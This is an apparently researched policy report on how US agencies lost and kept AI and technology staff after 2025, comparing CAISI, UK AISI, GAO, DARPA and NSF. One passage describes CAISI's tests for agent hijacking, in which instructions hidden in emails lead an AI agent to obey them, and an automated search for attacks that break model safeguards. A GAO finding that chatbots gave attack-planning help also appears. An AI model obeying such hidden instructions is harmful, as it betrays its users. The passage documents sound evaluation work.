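The dismissals reached the Digital Service on February 14. An unsigned email cited "restructuring and changes to USDS's mission", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025). One dismissed employee put the number at about 50, while Slodysko and Tau reported about 40, including only one engineer. Most of the others were designers, product managers, and hiring or contracting specialists. The engineer believed he had lost his job for endorsing Kamala Harris and criticizing Musk.

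About 65 people remained, and 21 of them resigned on February 25, writing that they would not help "dismantle critical public services". That left about 44 in a unit that had reported 230 people serving in 2024. The February dismissals and resignations explain only part of that drop. In FedScoop's *Trump's Tech Force treads familiar ground for former government tech leaders*, OPM director Scott Kupor said the unit had 70 to 75 employees by December.

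GSA closed 18F on March 1. Thomas Shedd, who ran the office's parent service at GSA, told staff in a 1 a.m. email that 18F was "non-critical", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). That article counted about 90 employees, while a GSA employee quoted in Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) said there were about 85. Shedd also announced that the parent service would shrink by half and do only critical work and work required by law, as FedScoop's *GSA to reduce tech services arm by 50%, eliminate non-statutory work* reported. The staffing cut reached 67%, according to the GSA inspector general's *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which warned of wasted money and worse service for customer agencies.

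### Why recent and fixed-term hires were easy to remove

An agency that wants to remove a career employee who has finished probation usually has to document poor performance or misconduct, or eliminate the position through a formal reduction in force. Dismissing a probationer takes much less effort. According to GAO, agencies in early 2025 could consider a probationer's performance and conduct, and whether keeping the person would serve the agency's goals.

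A talent surge makes this weakness worse because it hires so many people at about the same time. The AI Talent Surge began in October 2023, so anyone it had placed in a job with a two-year trial period was still in that period in February 2025. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) found that about a quarter of the federal job listings specifying AI skills since 2016 had appeared in 2024 or later, and concluded that many of the recent hires were still in their trial period when the cuts began. The Tech Force could have the same problem, because most fellows hired after January 2027 will still be in their trial period when the next president takes office in January 2029.

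Fixed-term staff whose appointments were about to expire could lose their jobs without being dismissed, and the hiring freeze that began in January 2025 left them fewer permanent jobs to move into.

18F had a different weakness. Shedd's rule protected work that the law required, and that did not include 18F's consulting. Most of 18F's staff were on fixed terms, some for four years, but longer terms would not have saved anyone's job because the administration eliminated the whole office.

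The courts gave dismissed probationers little lasting help. In March, two federal district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate them, but higher courts suspended both orders, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). One of the district courts ruled in September that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their probationers, and the government appealed. A lawsuit this slow is of limited use to someone on a two-year appointment, which may be almost over by the time a court rules.

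### How many of the AI recruits remained

Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who joined the Biden administration in early 2024, told TIME that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year as part of the AI Talent Surge. She estimated that about 10% of them, which would be about 25 people, were still in the federal government in April 2025 (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, 2025).

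This is one person's estimate, and she had resigned 23 days into the new administration. It also doesn't separate people who lost their jobs from those who chose to leave. Other former officials told Bennett that the administration had quickly pushed out most of the recruits. They blamed the dismissals of probationary and "term" hires, the takeover of the Digital Service and the closure of 18F.

Kupor doubted that agencies had dismissed many AI experts. He told FedScoop that fewer than 7,000 probationary employees had lost their jobs across the government, and that he would be "really hard pressed to believe" that agencies had let go of AI talent they wanted to keep. But he had no data on AI or other technology hires. His total is close to the 6,697 probationary dismissals that GAO counted at 22 agencies, but even a total that small is consistent with Quirarte's estimate. If all 225 missing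 recruits had been dismissed on probation, they would have made up only about 3% of it.

The official total also understates how many people received dismissal notices. Federal Worker Rights' *DOGE's War on the Federal Workforce by the Numbers* (2025), from a site that takes the employees' side, says the administration tried to fire about 24,000 probationary employees. Some whom the courts briefly reinstated may have resigned later, and the data would then count them as voluntary departures. Revolving Door Project's *Attrition in the Early Months of the Trump Administration* (2025) found that OPM had begun counting performance-based firings and deaths in the same category, which made early figures even harder to interpret.

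Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI recruits who stayed, but loss rates for larger groups give a rough idea of how unusual Quirarte's 90% loss would be.

| Loss rate borrowed from | Share lost | Number left out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary staff at 11 agencies, 2025 | 19% | 203 |
| All GSA staff, 2025 | 47% | 132 |
| 18F's parent service | 67% | 83 |
| Quirarte's estimate, by April 2025 | 90% | 25 |

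GAO calculated the first two rates by dividing the year's departures by average headcount, so they are only approximate for a single cohort. The 11 agencies did not include GSA or the White House, which housed the central technology units.

The later record of the US Digital Corps suggests that 10% may be too low. More than 40 of its 2024 recruits were due to work on AI projects, and 87% of its July 2026 graduates were staying in full-time government jobs. If Quirarte's 250 included these recruits and most of them stayed, they alone would outnumber her 25. The surge probably lost most of the recruits in the units that the administration closed or remade, but its overall loss may well have been smaller than 90%.

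### Career staff left too

Between January 20 and the end of 2025, 19,519 people left federal jobs in technology, data and telecommunications, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year*. After new hires, the net loss was 17,228. Only about 450 of those who left were laid off, and many of the others retired, resigned or accepted the deferred resignation offer.

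Whether these departures were voluntary is disputed. In its deferred resignation email, OPM warned employees that it could not promise "the certainty of your position", and many former employees said they had left because of threatened layoffs or a toxic workplace. Kupor called the overwhelming majority of departures across the government voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). Either way, the agency lost an experienced employee without having to meet the legal tests for dismissal.

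The most reliable comparison between recent hires and established staff comes from GAO's study of 11 agencies with health or safety missions, where 19% of probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15% of all employees. The figure for all employees includes those on probation, so the table below also gives a separate rate, calculated from GAO's counts, for employees who were not on probation.

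| Agency | Probationary staff who left | Other staff who left |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 42% | 28% |
| Energy | 34% | 15% |
| Health and Human Services | 34% | 23% |
| Commerce | 28% | 20% |
| Interior | 22% | 33% |
| Defense | 14% | 14% |
| All 11 agencies | 19% | 14% |

Overall, probationers were about a third more likely to leave than other staff. The gap was much larger at Energy and almost zero at Defense. Interior's result probably reflects its seasonal workers, since 46% of all National Park Service staff left but only 15% of its probationers did.

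Probationers left in much the same ways as everyone else, even though they had few job protections. In both groups, about 79% of departures were resignations or retirements, and about 18% were involuntary. Some probationers may have resigned because they expected to be dismissed.

These figures can't show how people on fixed-term appointments fared. GAO could not separate new hires from employees on probation after a promotion to supervisor. Its later report counts departures among people with time-limited jobs, but not how many people held them, so nobody can calculate a departure rate. It also puts the expiry of temporary appointments in the same category as dismissals for poor performance, with a combined total of 39,848.

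The losses affected work that agencies were still responsible for. Nextgov/FCW reported that the losses stalled the overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed the modernization of tax systems. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said there had been no major system disruptions across the government.

### Departures after earlier elections

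The losses of 2025 were unusual for a change of president. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used the career records of more than three million employees from 1988 to 2011 to compare departures in the first year of each presidency with those in other years. It accounted for employees' age, occupation, agency, years of service and local unemployment, and used expert ratings to identify agencies whose missions leaned the opposite way from the president's politics.

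The effect was clearest among senior executives, the career managers just below political appointees. In the working paper that Bolton and colleagues first released in 2016, about 7.7% of these managers left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 departures in a group of 7,000. With no change of president, the expected departure rate over three years was 19.8% in agencies that shared the president's outlook and were high on his agenda. After a change of president, the expected rate in low-priority agencies with opposing missions was 25.9%, or 31% higher.

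Below the executive ranks, a new president made little difference to departures. In grades GS-13 to GS-15, the departure rate fell by 0.4 percentage points in the first year, perhaps because departing executives opened up chances for promotion. Most Tech Force fellows enter at GS-14, but the researchers grouped employees by rank, not by type of appointment, so the results provide little evidence about people on short terms.

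In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found that political appointees turned over when the party in power changed, but career civil servants did not. The two studies suggest that career status used to shield most employees from a change of president. In the earlier data, about 6.2% of employees left in an average year, less than half the 2025 rate at the 11 agencies GAO examined. The samples differ because the older study excluded the Defense Department, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

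### When a new party replaces the staff

The effect of political turnover on public services is hard to measure because voters tend to remove governments that were already performing badly. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) therefore compares Brazilian towns where the ruling party barely lost the mayoral election with towns where it barely won. These towns should be similar on average, so later differences are probably due to the change of party.

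Test scores in town-run schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower the year after a new party won. A drop of 0.08 would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. That is small for one student, but it affected whole school systems. The 2023 replication *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* reproduced the main results.

In the earlier working paper, Akhtari and colleagues found that a change of party raised the share of schools with a new headmaster by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers new to their school by 11 points. Headmaster replacement rose mostly among political appointees, and much less among those chosen by competition or by the school community. Local schools outside the mayor's control had no comparable rise in turnover or fall in test scores, so a general local problem is an unlikely explanation. Total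 town spending did not fall, and scores dropped whether the winning party was on the left or the right.

New headmasters had less experience, but this did not fully explain the lower scores. Staff in the affected schools also reported less teacher training and less collaboration. This suggests that replacing people disrupts the work of those who stay, which could also happen in a small AI testing team. The effect may differ in size, though, because teaching children and evaluating AI models are very different jobs.

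### Waste, trust and a new government's right to choose

Former officials called the removals wasteful because the government soon began looking for similar people. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes better government, said keeping the earlier programs might have been cheaper than building a new one, according to MeriTalk. Deirdre Mulligan, who had led the Biden White House's AI office, told Bennett that many people would now "think twice" about working in government. Quirarte also expected recruiting to be much harder.

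Asked whether the layoffs and turmoil had hurt recruiting, Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that "the answer is unequivocally no" and that the shortage of technical skills was much older than the Trump administration. The Tech Force's thousands of applicants partly support him, but their number doesn't show how many people would have applied without the dismissals, or how many experienced engineers stayed away. Amy Paris, a former Digital Service product manager, told FedScoop that it was hard to see very experienced people joining a "risky environment", but that a poor job market might make the program attractive to young developers. The dismissals could therefore have made senior evaluators harder to recruit even if OPM had plenty of applicants.

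There is also a democratic case for letting a new government replace staff. Voters choose a president partly to change what agencies do, and employees who oppose the change can slow it down. Bolton and colleagues cite research on the Reagan years, when some career staff stayed and resisted his policies. Akhtari and colleagues acknowledge that political control can make officials more accountable and align them with elected leaders.

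GSA's inspector general found that 18F's parent service had broken federal hiring rules and mismanaged recruitment incentives, according to FedScoop's *GSA tech services arm violated hiring rules, misused recruitment incentives, watchdog says*. These findings justified changing how the service was run, but they don't show that 18F's engineers did poor work.

The democratic case is strongest for officials who set policy. Akhtari and colleagues doubt that it applies as strongly to teachers and others who provide services directly. In AI oversight, elected leaders can reasonably decide which risks matter most and how strictly to regulate companies, but whether a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on who won the election. A new government can change what its evaluators test, or let their appointments expire, without dismissing them in the middle of an evaluation.

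## How the bodies that test frontier AI are staffed

CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, has kept working through a change of president, two name changes and the loss of several leaders. So far, expiring appointments seem to have harmed it less than its small budget, political interference and lack of legal authority. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, also has no regulatory powers, but it has far more money and appears to have more influence.

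### Founding and the cuts of February 2025

The Biden administration created the unit inside NIST in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in 2026. Elizabeth Kelly became director in early 2024, and MeriTalk reported five more leadership appointments soon afterward, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

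Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025. Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the new administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees from NIST's staff of roughly 3,400. Most of the institute's staff were on probation, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025), so the dismissals could have been fatal to it. A new body shares this weakness with a talent surge, because both hire almost everyone at about the same time.

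Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, put the number of planned NIST dismissals at 497. Frazier argued that any president needs NIST's work, because the agency handles the technical side of policies that others choose and doesn't set the country's AI priorities. The argument answers a possible defense of the dismissals, that removing people with a cautious approach to AI might help a president who wanted faster progress.

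Both articles described a plan, and CAISI does not appear to have published how many people it lost. If it lost probationary staff at the same rate as the whole Commerce Department (28% in 2025), it kept most of its people, and its later work is more consistent with that than with the predictions of collapse. Christiano was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, more than two years after joining. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing, which may have helped.

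### What survived the change of president

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024. In spring 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

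CAISI's agreements give it access to models before and after release and let it share results confidentially with the companies, according to NIST (2026). Companies also waive their terms of service so that evaluators can attack a model's safeguards without violating them. The agreements are between organizations, so CAISI keeps its access when an evaluator leaves, but a company could still withdraw. Government support has also been uneven. In May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

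CAISI has also built some of its evaluators' expertise into software. One project tests for agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. For these tests, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and had AI models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published early results in January 2025 and released improved code that other evaluators could use.

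A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. CAISSI therefore built a system that searches for attacks automatically, refines the promising ones and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. New employees can run this search even if they have little experience inventing attacks, but someone still has to notice if it is overlooking an entire type of attack.

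Guidelines preserve another part of what the staff know. By March 2026, CAISI had released draft guidelines for running automated evaluations that others can check and repeat. NIST also listed publications on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring AI systems after release.

Some of the expertise is in other agencies. CAISSI chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, whose members include the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies employ specialists in particular hazards, whom they also need for other work. If CAISSI lost its own biologists, it could ask these agencies for help while it hired replacements. Evaluators who know how to test a model would be harder to replace, since model testing is CAISSI's own specialty.

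An argument for a talent surge comes from the think tank IFP, which expects most of CAISSI's early technical work to go into building sets of tests that could run for many years before needing major updates. CAISSI could therefore hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests.

This seems right about the software used to run a test but too optimistic about the questions in it. Models can outgrow a test within months, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and evaluators then need a harder one. IFP itself warns that running evaluations takes more than executing a benchmark, because skilled people have to elicit the model's abilities and look for flawed questions. People hired in a surge could build the first tests quickly, but CAISI would need experienced staff for as long as companies released new models.

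### Leadership and publication in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. Earlier in the year, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

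The removal suggests a problem with recruiting from AI companies. Only a few companies build frontier models, so they employ many of the people who know the most about testing them. If the government is in a dispute with one of those companies, that company's former employees may be unacceptable to the White House however good they are. Candidates might also hesitate to leave a well-paid job for a post that could end within a week.

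Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, Axios' *Scoop* reported. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while still running the rest of the institute. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

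Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISSI was expected to continue testing models internally. Under the order, companies could volunteer their models for government review up to 30 days before wider release. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

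The pause was partial. NIST lists a CAISSI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and CAISSI helped produce the DualChem benchmark in October. But in August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped.

Even if the testing continued unchanged, the pause could weaken CAISI over time. Outside researchers can't find mistakes in an evaluation they never see. Publication also matters to the scientists CAISI wants to hire, because it lets them show future employers what they have done. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, which advertised a research post at the center in December 2025, listed papers for publication among the team's products. Researchers on short appointments may be especially reluctant to do work they can't show anyone.

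### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISSI. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

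Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by November, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The records of the two proposed supervisors partly support each side. Kratsios told lawmakers that CAISSI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISSI to stop publishing. White House backing could therefore make CAISSI larger and better connected, but its results harder for anyone outside the administration to check.

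The move also has a drawback for staffing. CAISI is small enough that three senior people could be a substantial part of its technical leadership. If they spend their days advising the White House, less experienced evaluators will have fewer people to learn from.

### Test results that nobody has to use

CAISSI's evaluators can find a danger and still be unable to act on it. According to Transformer, CAISSI's test results seem to have had little effect on the administration's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable in 2026. CAISSI appears to have tested the model in question days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was briefed on its abilities, but the decision came out of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISSI also played only a marginal part in the decision to delay, and later approve, OpenAI's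 GPT-5.6.

According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to listen to it. Hiring more evaluators would not have solved this problem. Most of CAISI's current tasks come from Lutnick's instructions and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which, as IFP points out, recommends actions to agencies but does not legally bind them.

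The institute survived Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, despite its weak legal basis, and the new administration gave it a new name and new tasks. But without a firmer legal basis, CAISI depends on each administration's goodwill. A law establishing the center and its duties would make it harder to sideline or abolish, and Transformer suggests that the added stability might also attract talent. Such a law would not require anyone to act on test results unless Congress included that duty.

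### Money, pay and contracts

Congress gave CAISSI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, brought its funding for the year to about $15 million. Without new money, that funding would fall by a third after the fiscal year ended on September 30. The president's budget request for 2027 included $27 million for CAISSI, while IFP estimated that it would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks properly.

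IFP's cost model gives a rough idea of how many people each budget would support. It puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. It adds 10% for other overhead, and then a further 18% of that total for contracts, grants and computing power. A yearly budget of B dollars therefore supports about

B / (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)

employees.

| Funding | Millions of dollars a year | Employees it could support |
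|---|---|---|
| Congress's 2026 appropriation | 10 | 22 |
| Appropriation and loan, 2026 | 15 | 33 |
| President's request for 2027 | 27 | 59 |
| IFP's estimate of full need | 84 | 185 |

These figures are estimates rather than actual headcounts. IFP applies the same high salary to everyone, so a center with many junior or administrative staff could afford more people. CAISI can also get help from people it doesn't employ. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers and nonprofit partners as well as job applicants. Still, if 33 employees cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, foreign models and technical guidelines, losing two or three could leave a subject with nobody who knows it well.

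The research post that NIST advertised in December 2025 paid between $120,579 and $195,200. IFP argues that the top of that range should be the middle of the range for CAISSI's technical staff, and that senior researchers and team leaders need more for the center to compete with companies. NIST already has legal authority to pay some scientists above the usual ceiling, so the obstacle is partly its budget. CAISSI may also have to compete with other government employers, since most Tech Force recruits earn at least $150,000, often for software work that doesn't require research experience.

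In another notice, on USAJOBS, NIST sought someone to evaluate AI models used in biology. It asked for skills that the Tech Force listings leave out: designing national-security tests, calculating how uncertain the results are, and judging what a model's abilities mean for biosecurity. NIST used direct-hire authority for the post. The appointment could be extended for up to four years and might begin with a one-year trial period, under the same certification rule as probation.

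The duties in the notice don't look temporary, since the evaluator has to "continuously adapt evaluation strategies" as AI changes. One notice can't show what contracts the rest of the staff have, but if the early recruits had similar terms, the first four-year appointments will run out in early 2028. That may be one reason term limits have caused so little visible loss so far. In that case, CAISSI could also lose much of its founding staff within a short period, just as it has learned to manage without a permanent director.

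NIST seems to know that recruiting is difficult. At the end of its March 2026 presentation, it asked its advisory committee how it could hire talented AI researchers faster.

### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The British government also founded its institute in late 2023. In February 2025 it changed the name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on social issues such as bias and disinformation, Meyer reported. Unlike the American renamings, this doesn't seem to have been followed by a long fight over who controlled the institute.

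The Associated Press says that CAISSI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISSI. These comparisons roughly agree, because the first counts only CAISSI's $10 million appropriation and the second appears to include the loan. Both put the British budget at between $80 million and $90 million, and IFP thinks CAISSI needs close to that amount. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on such a center if it spent the same share of its total government budget as the United Kingdom does.

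UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, according to Transformer. It has almost six times the money, so it can spend up to about twice as much per employee. The difference could go toward pay, computing power or outside research. The last two would help the same number of evaluators do more.

Some evidence suggests that UK AISI gets better results than CAISI. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier credited government researchers in both countries with finding unknown weaknesses in their models, at a time when CAISI already had its current name. The American contribution may have shrunk since then, or it may have become less visible because CAISI's agreements allow it to report problems to a company in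 confidence. The number of published vulnerabilities isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so legal authority can't explain its greater influence. Its close ties to the rest of government probably help. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. So the British institute has also had temporary leadership, and its evaluators also work close to the head of government, but its findings still appear in public, at least in the companies' own documents.

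Neither comparison with CAISI covers contract lengths or turnover, so UK AISI's record is better evidence for the value of money and political support than for any particular type of appointment.

### GAO's permanent staff

GAO, Congress's audit office, tests AI from a more secure position. It set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019 and soon planned to expand it to meet demand from Congress, according to *GAO Seeks to Expand Science & Technology Assessment Team* (Rivers, 2019). The agency's head at the time testified that the team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in a year (Dodaro, 2025). The team has also written about the malicious use of generative AI (GAO).

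In November 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that, in tests by GAO staff that spring, four leading chatbots had produced information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO did not need the companies' agreement to run these tests because the chatbots were already on the market. CAISI, by contrast, depends on companies agreeing to provide models before release. GAO also answers to Congress, so the White House officials who paused CAISI's reports could not have stopped this one.

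GAO's staff tend to stay for a long time. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* projects that 36% of its senior executives and 20% of its supervisory analysts will be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal year 2026. An agency that relied on tours of duty would have few people close to retirement. Long-serving staff give GAO a permanent core, but it will soon have to pass on their decades of experience, and it has little money to hire successors.

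GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025. Its 2026 budget paid for 3,353, and its 2027 request would pay for 3,210, a fall of almost 10% in two years. It hired only 48 staff in 2025, along with 196 interns, and now expects to fill only the most essential vacancies. These figures cover all of GAO, so its science and technology team may be doing better or worse. But they show that an agency with permanent jobs can still slowly lose people when its budget doesn't keep up with its costs.

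GAO's staff have secure jobs, but the agency can't substitute for CAISI. An audit agency can show Congress that safeguards on public products are failing, but only after people are already using them. GAO ran its tests in spring, finished its report in October and released it in November. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all brought out newer models. CAISI can examine a model before its public release, while the company still has time to fix what the evaluators find.

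## Agencies that have long run on rotating experts

Some agencies have used short-term experts for decades and kept their capacity. The best-known American examples are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to develop new military technology, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities. Their records are the strongest evidence that an agency can keep its capacity while its experts rotate. But both agencies choose and manage research, and rotation probably suits that work better than it suits overseeing companies.

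### How a DARPA program changes hands

DARPA has about 100 program managers, who come from universities, companies, the military and other agencies. They usually stay for less than five years, which DARPA's *Program Managers* presents as an advantage because it creates urgency. Since 1998, Congress has let the agency hire scientists and engineers outside the normal process for up to four years, with a possible two-year extension. Joshua Elliott, the guest in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, served from 2017 to 2023.

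A DARPA program usually starts with a manager's own idea. The manager has to convince the agency's leaders that the goal matters, that the approach is new, and that tests along the way will show whether it is working. Companies and universities then submit proposals to compete for contracts, which DARPA often divides into phases with measurable goals. The manager follows the teams' progress and can change the plan or stop funding work that misses its goals.

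Programs often last three to five years, so managers commonly leave before all their programs end. The head of the technical office then gives each unfinished program to a new manager or one who already runs others. The successor takes over the signed contracts, budget and goals, and the research teams keep working during the handover.

The files don't always record why the first manager chose one team over another or set a goal at a certain level, but people who stay can often explain. Career staff handle contracts, money, security and legal questions, while contracting officers, some of them in the military services, keep the official contract records. Support contractors track spending, organize reviews and read the teams' reports, and they may serve several managers in a row. Private firms therefore hold much of DARPA's institutional memory of its programs. An AI oversight body could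 copy this arrangement only if its support contractors didn't also work for AI developers.

DARPA also has less technical knowledge to lose than its reputation suggests. It has no laboratories of its own, so the people who know how a new sensor works are mostly at the companies and universities that built it. If the sensor succeeds, the military services may buy it and have their permanent staff maintain it. CAISI runs many of its tests itself, so a departing evaluator may take away knowledge that no contractor or customer has.

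### What explains DARPA's success

DARPA's admirers often credit its managers' short terms for its success. Yerger's economic case study of the agency groups the usual explanations into three: trust and autonomy, a small agency that leaves the research to others, and "limited tenure and urgency". The effect of tenure is hard to separate from the effects of the other two because nearly all DARPA managers serve short terms, which leaves no long-serving group to compare them with.

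Research on the wider "ARPA model", which other departments have copied, puts more weight on managers' authority. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) identified the model's key elements as a flexible organization and program directors with the power to design programs, select projects and manage them actively. They thought the model best suited to mission-driven research on early-stage technologies.

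The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about the Energy Department's version of DARPA. It named a director with the skills to sustain a culture of empowerment, program directors with real authority over their projects, and active project management as three organizational features that benefit the agency, but did not list short terms.

Short terms may still help indirectly. A leading researcher might accept four years in government but refuse a career there, and an agency may be more willing to give someone wide discretion if it knows when they will leave. Neither effect would help a body whose experts have little authority. Giving CAISSI's evaluators the same term limits as DARPA's managers, but not the same powers, would copy the less important part of the model.

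Rotation also has a drawback in these agencies. According to The Learning Agency's *Lessons on ARPA Failures*, ARPA programs often repeat earlier mistakes because there is too little information about how previous programs failed. Researchers have studied the same kind of forgetting in factories. DARPA's way of working makes this forgetting tolerable but doesn't prevent it. The agency expects many of its projects to fail, so repeating a mistake wastes money and time but rarely does much other harm.

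### The National Science Foundation's rotators

NSF uses rotators alongside a much larger permanent staff. Most rotators are on loan from their universities under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A smaller group take leave from their institutions and become temporary federal employees, usually for a year or two. As program directors, rotators review research proposals, find outside experts to assess them, and recommend which NSF should fund.

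NSF relies on borrowed staff more than other science agencies do. In fiscal year 2015 it had 176 people on loan under the act, compared with 78 at the National Institutes of Health and 55 at NASA, according to FYI, a science policy news service. The table combines figures from GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) with later ones from Zhang's *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (2026).

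| Posts at NSF | Period | Share held by rotators |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2008–2017 average | about 15% |
| Program directors | Fiscal year 2016 | 35% |
| Executives in the research directorates | November 2017 | 33% |
| Division directors | October 2024 | 50% |
| Assistant directors, who led the directorates | October 2024 | 75% |

Rotators made up a small share of NSF's staff but held many of its most senior scientific posts, so the agency often paired them with career staff. In November 2017, rotators led six of the seven directorates, each with a career deputy. Lower down, rotating and permanent program directors frequently shared a program, typically with a permanent employee in the lead. One rotator told GAO that the permanent staff were good at training newcomers.

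One career program director said that a rotator who took an executive post without a career partner knew little about how NSF worked, which caused inefficiencies for the first year, half of a two-year loan. NSF didn't require pairing, and in two divisions rotators held both of the top posts.

One permanent NSF employee told GAO that she saw no chance of promotion because the agency replaced departing rotators in executive posts with other rotators. But another had risen to an executive post, and 32 of the 88 executives in the research directorates had previously held staff-level jobs at NSF. An agency that reserves its best posts for rotators could still drive away the career staff those rotators depend on.

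### What rotators cost

In 2012, NSF spent about $6.7 million more on borrowed scientists, called rotators, than permanent employees would have cost, or roughly $35,000 per rotator. NSF Office of Inspector General (2021) listed the extra cost among the program's challenges, along with rotators' unfamiliarity with government procedures.

Much of the extra cost came from salaries. Borrowed scientists keep their university pay, even when it exceeds the federal limit. In 2017, 63 of the 162 earned more than the $187,000 maximum for senior federal executives, with an average of about $224,000. More than half of the 63 worked in the directorates for computing and engineering. NSF rejected a salary cap, partly because it would have made recruiting in those fields harder. An AI oversight body could use the same law to borrow well-paid computer science professors, but not engineers from AI companies.

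NSF asked universities to pay 10% of each new rotator's salary and benefits. It also stopped compensating rotators for lost consulting income and limited their paid trips home to 12 a year. *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022), NSF's own evaluation, found that by fiscal year 2019 rotators cost less than comparable federal employees.

That comparison covers only salaries and benefits. Judging by the study's chart, the saving was less than $2 million a year. The comparison left out living allowances and research trips, which had cost about $4.2 million in 2017. If those costs stayed anywhere near that level, rotators probably remained more expensive overall, although the study also omitted some costs of permanent employees.

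### What NSF knew about the results

GAO's main criticism in 2018 was that NSF could not show what rotators contributed. Each directorate decided when to use them, without an agency-wide plan for balancing rotators and permanent staff. NSF had held focus groups on the program's benefits and problems but had not fully evaluated its results. Officials said evaluation was difficult partly because rotators and permanent staff did the same work together.

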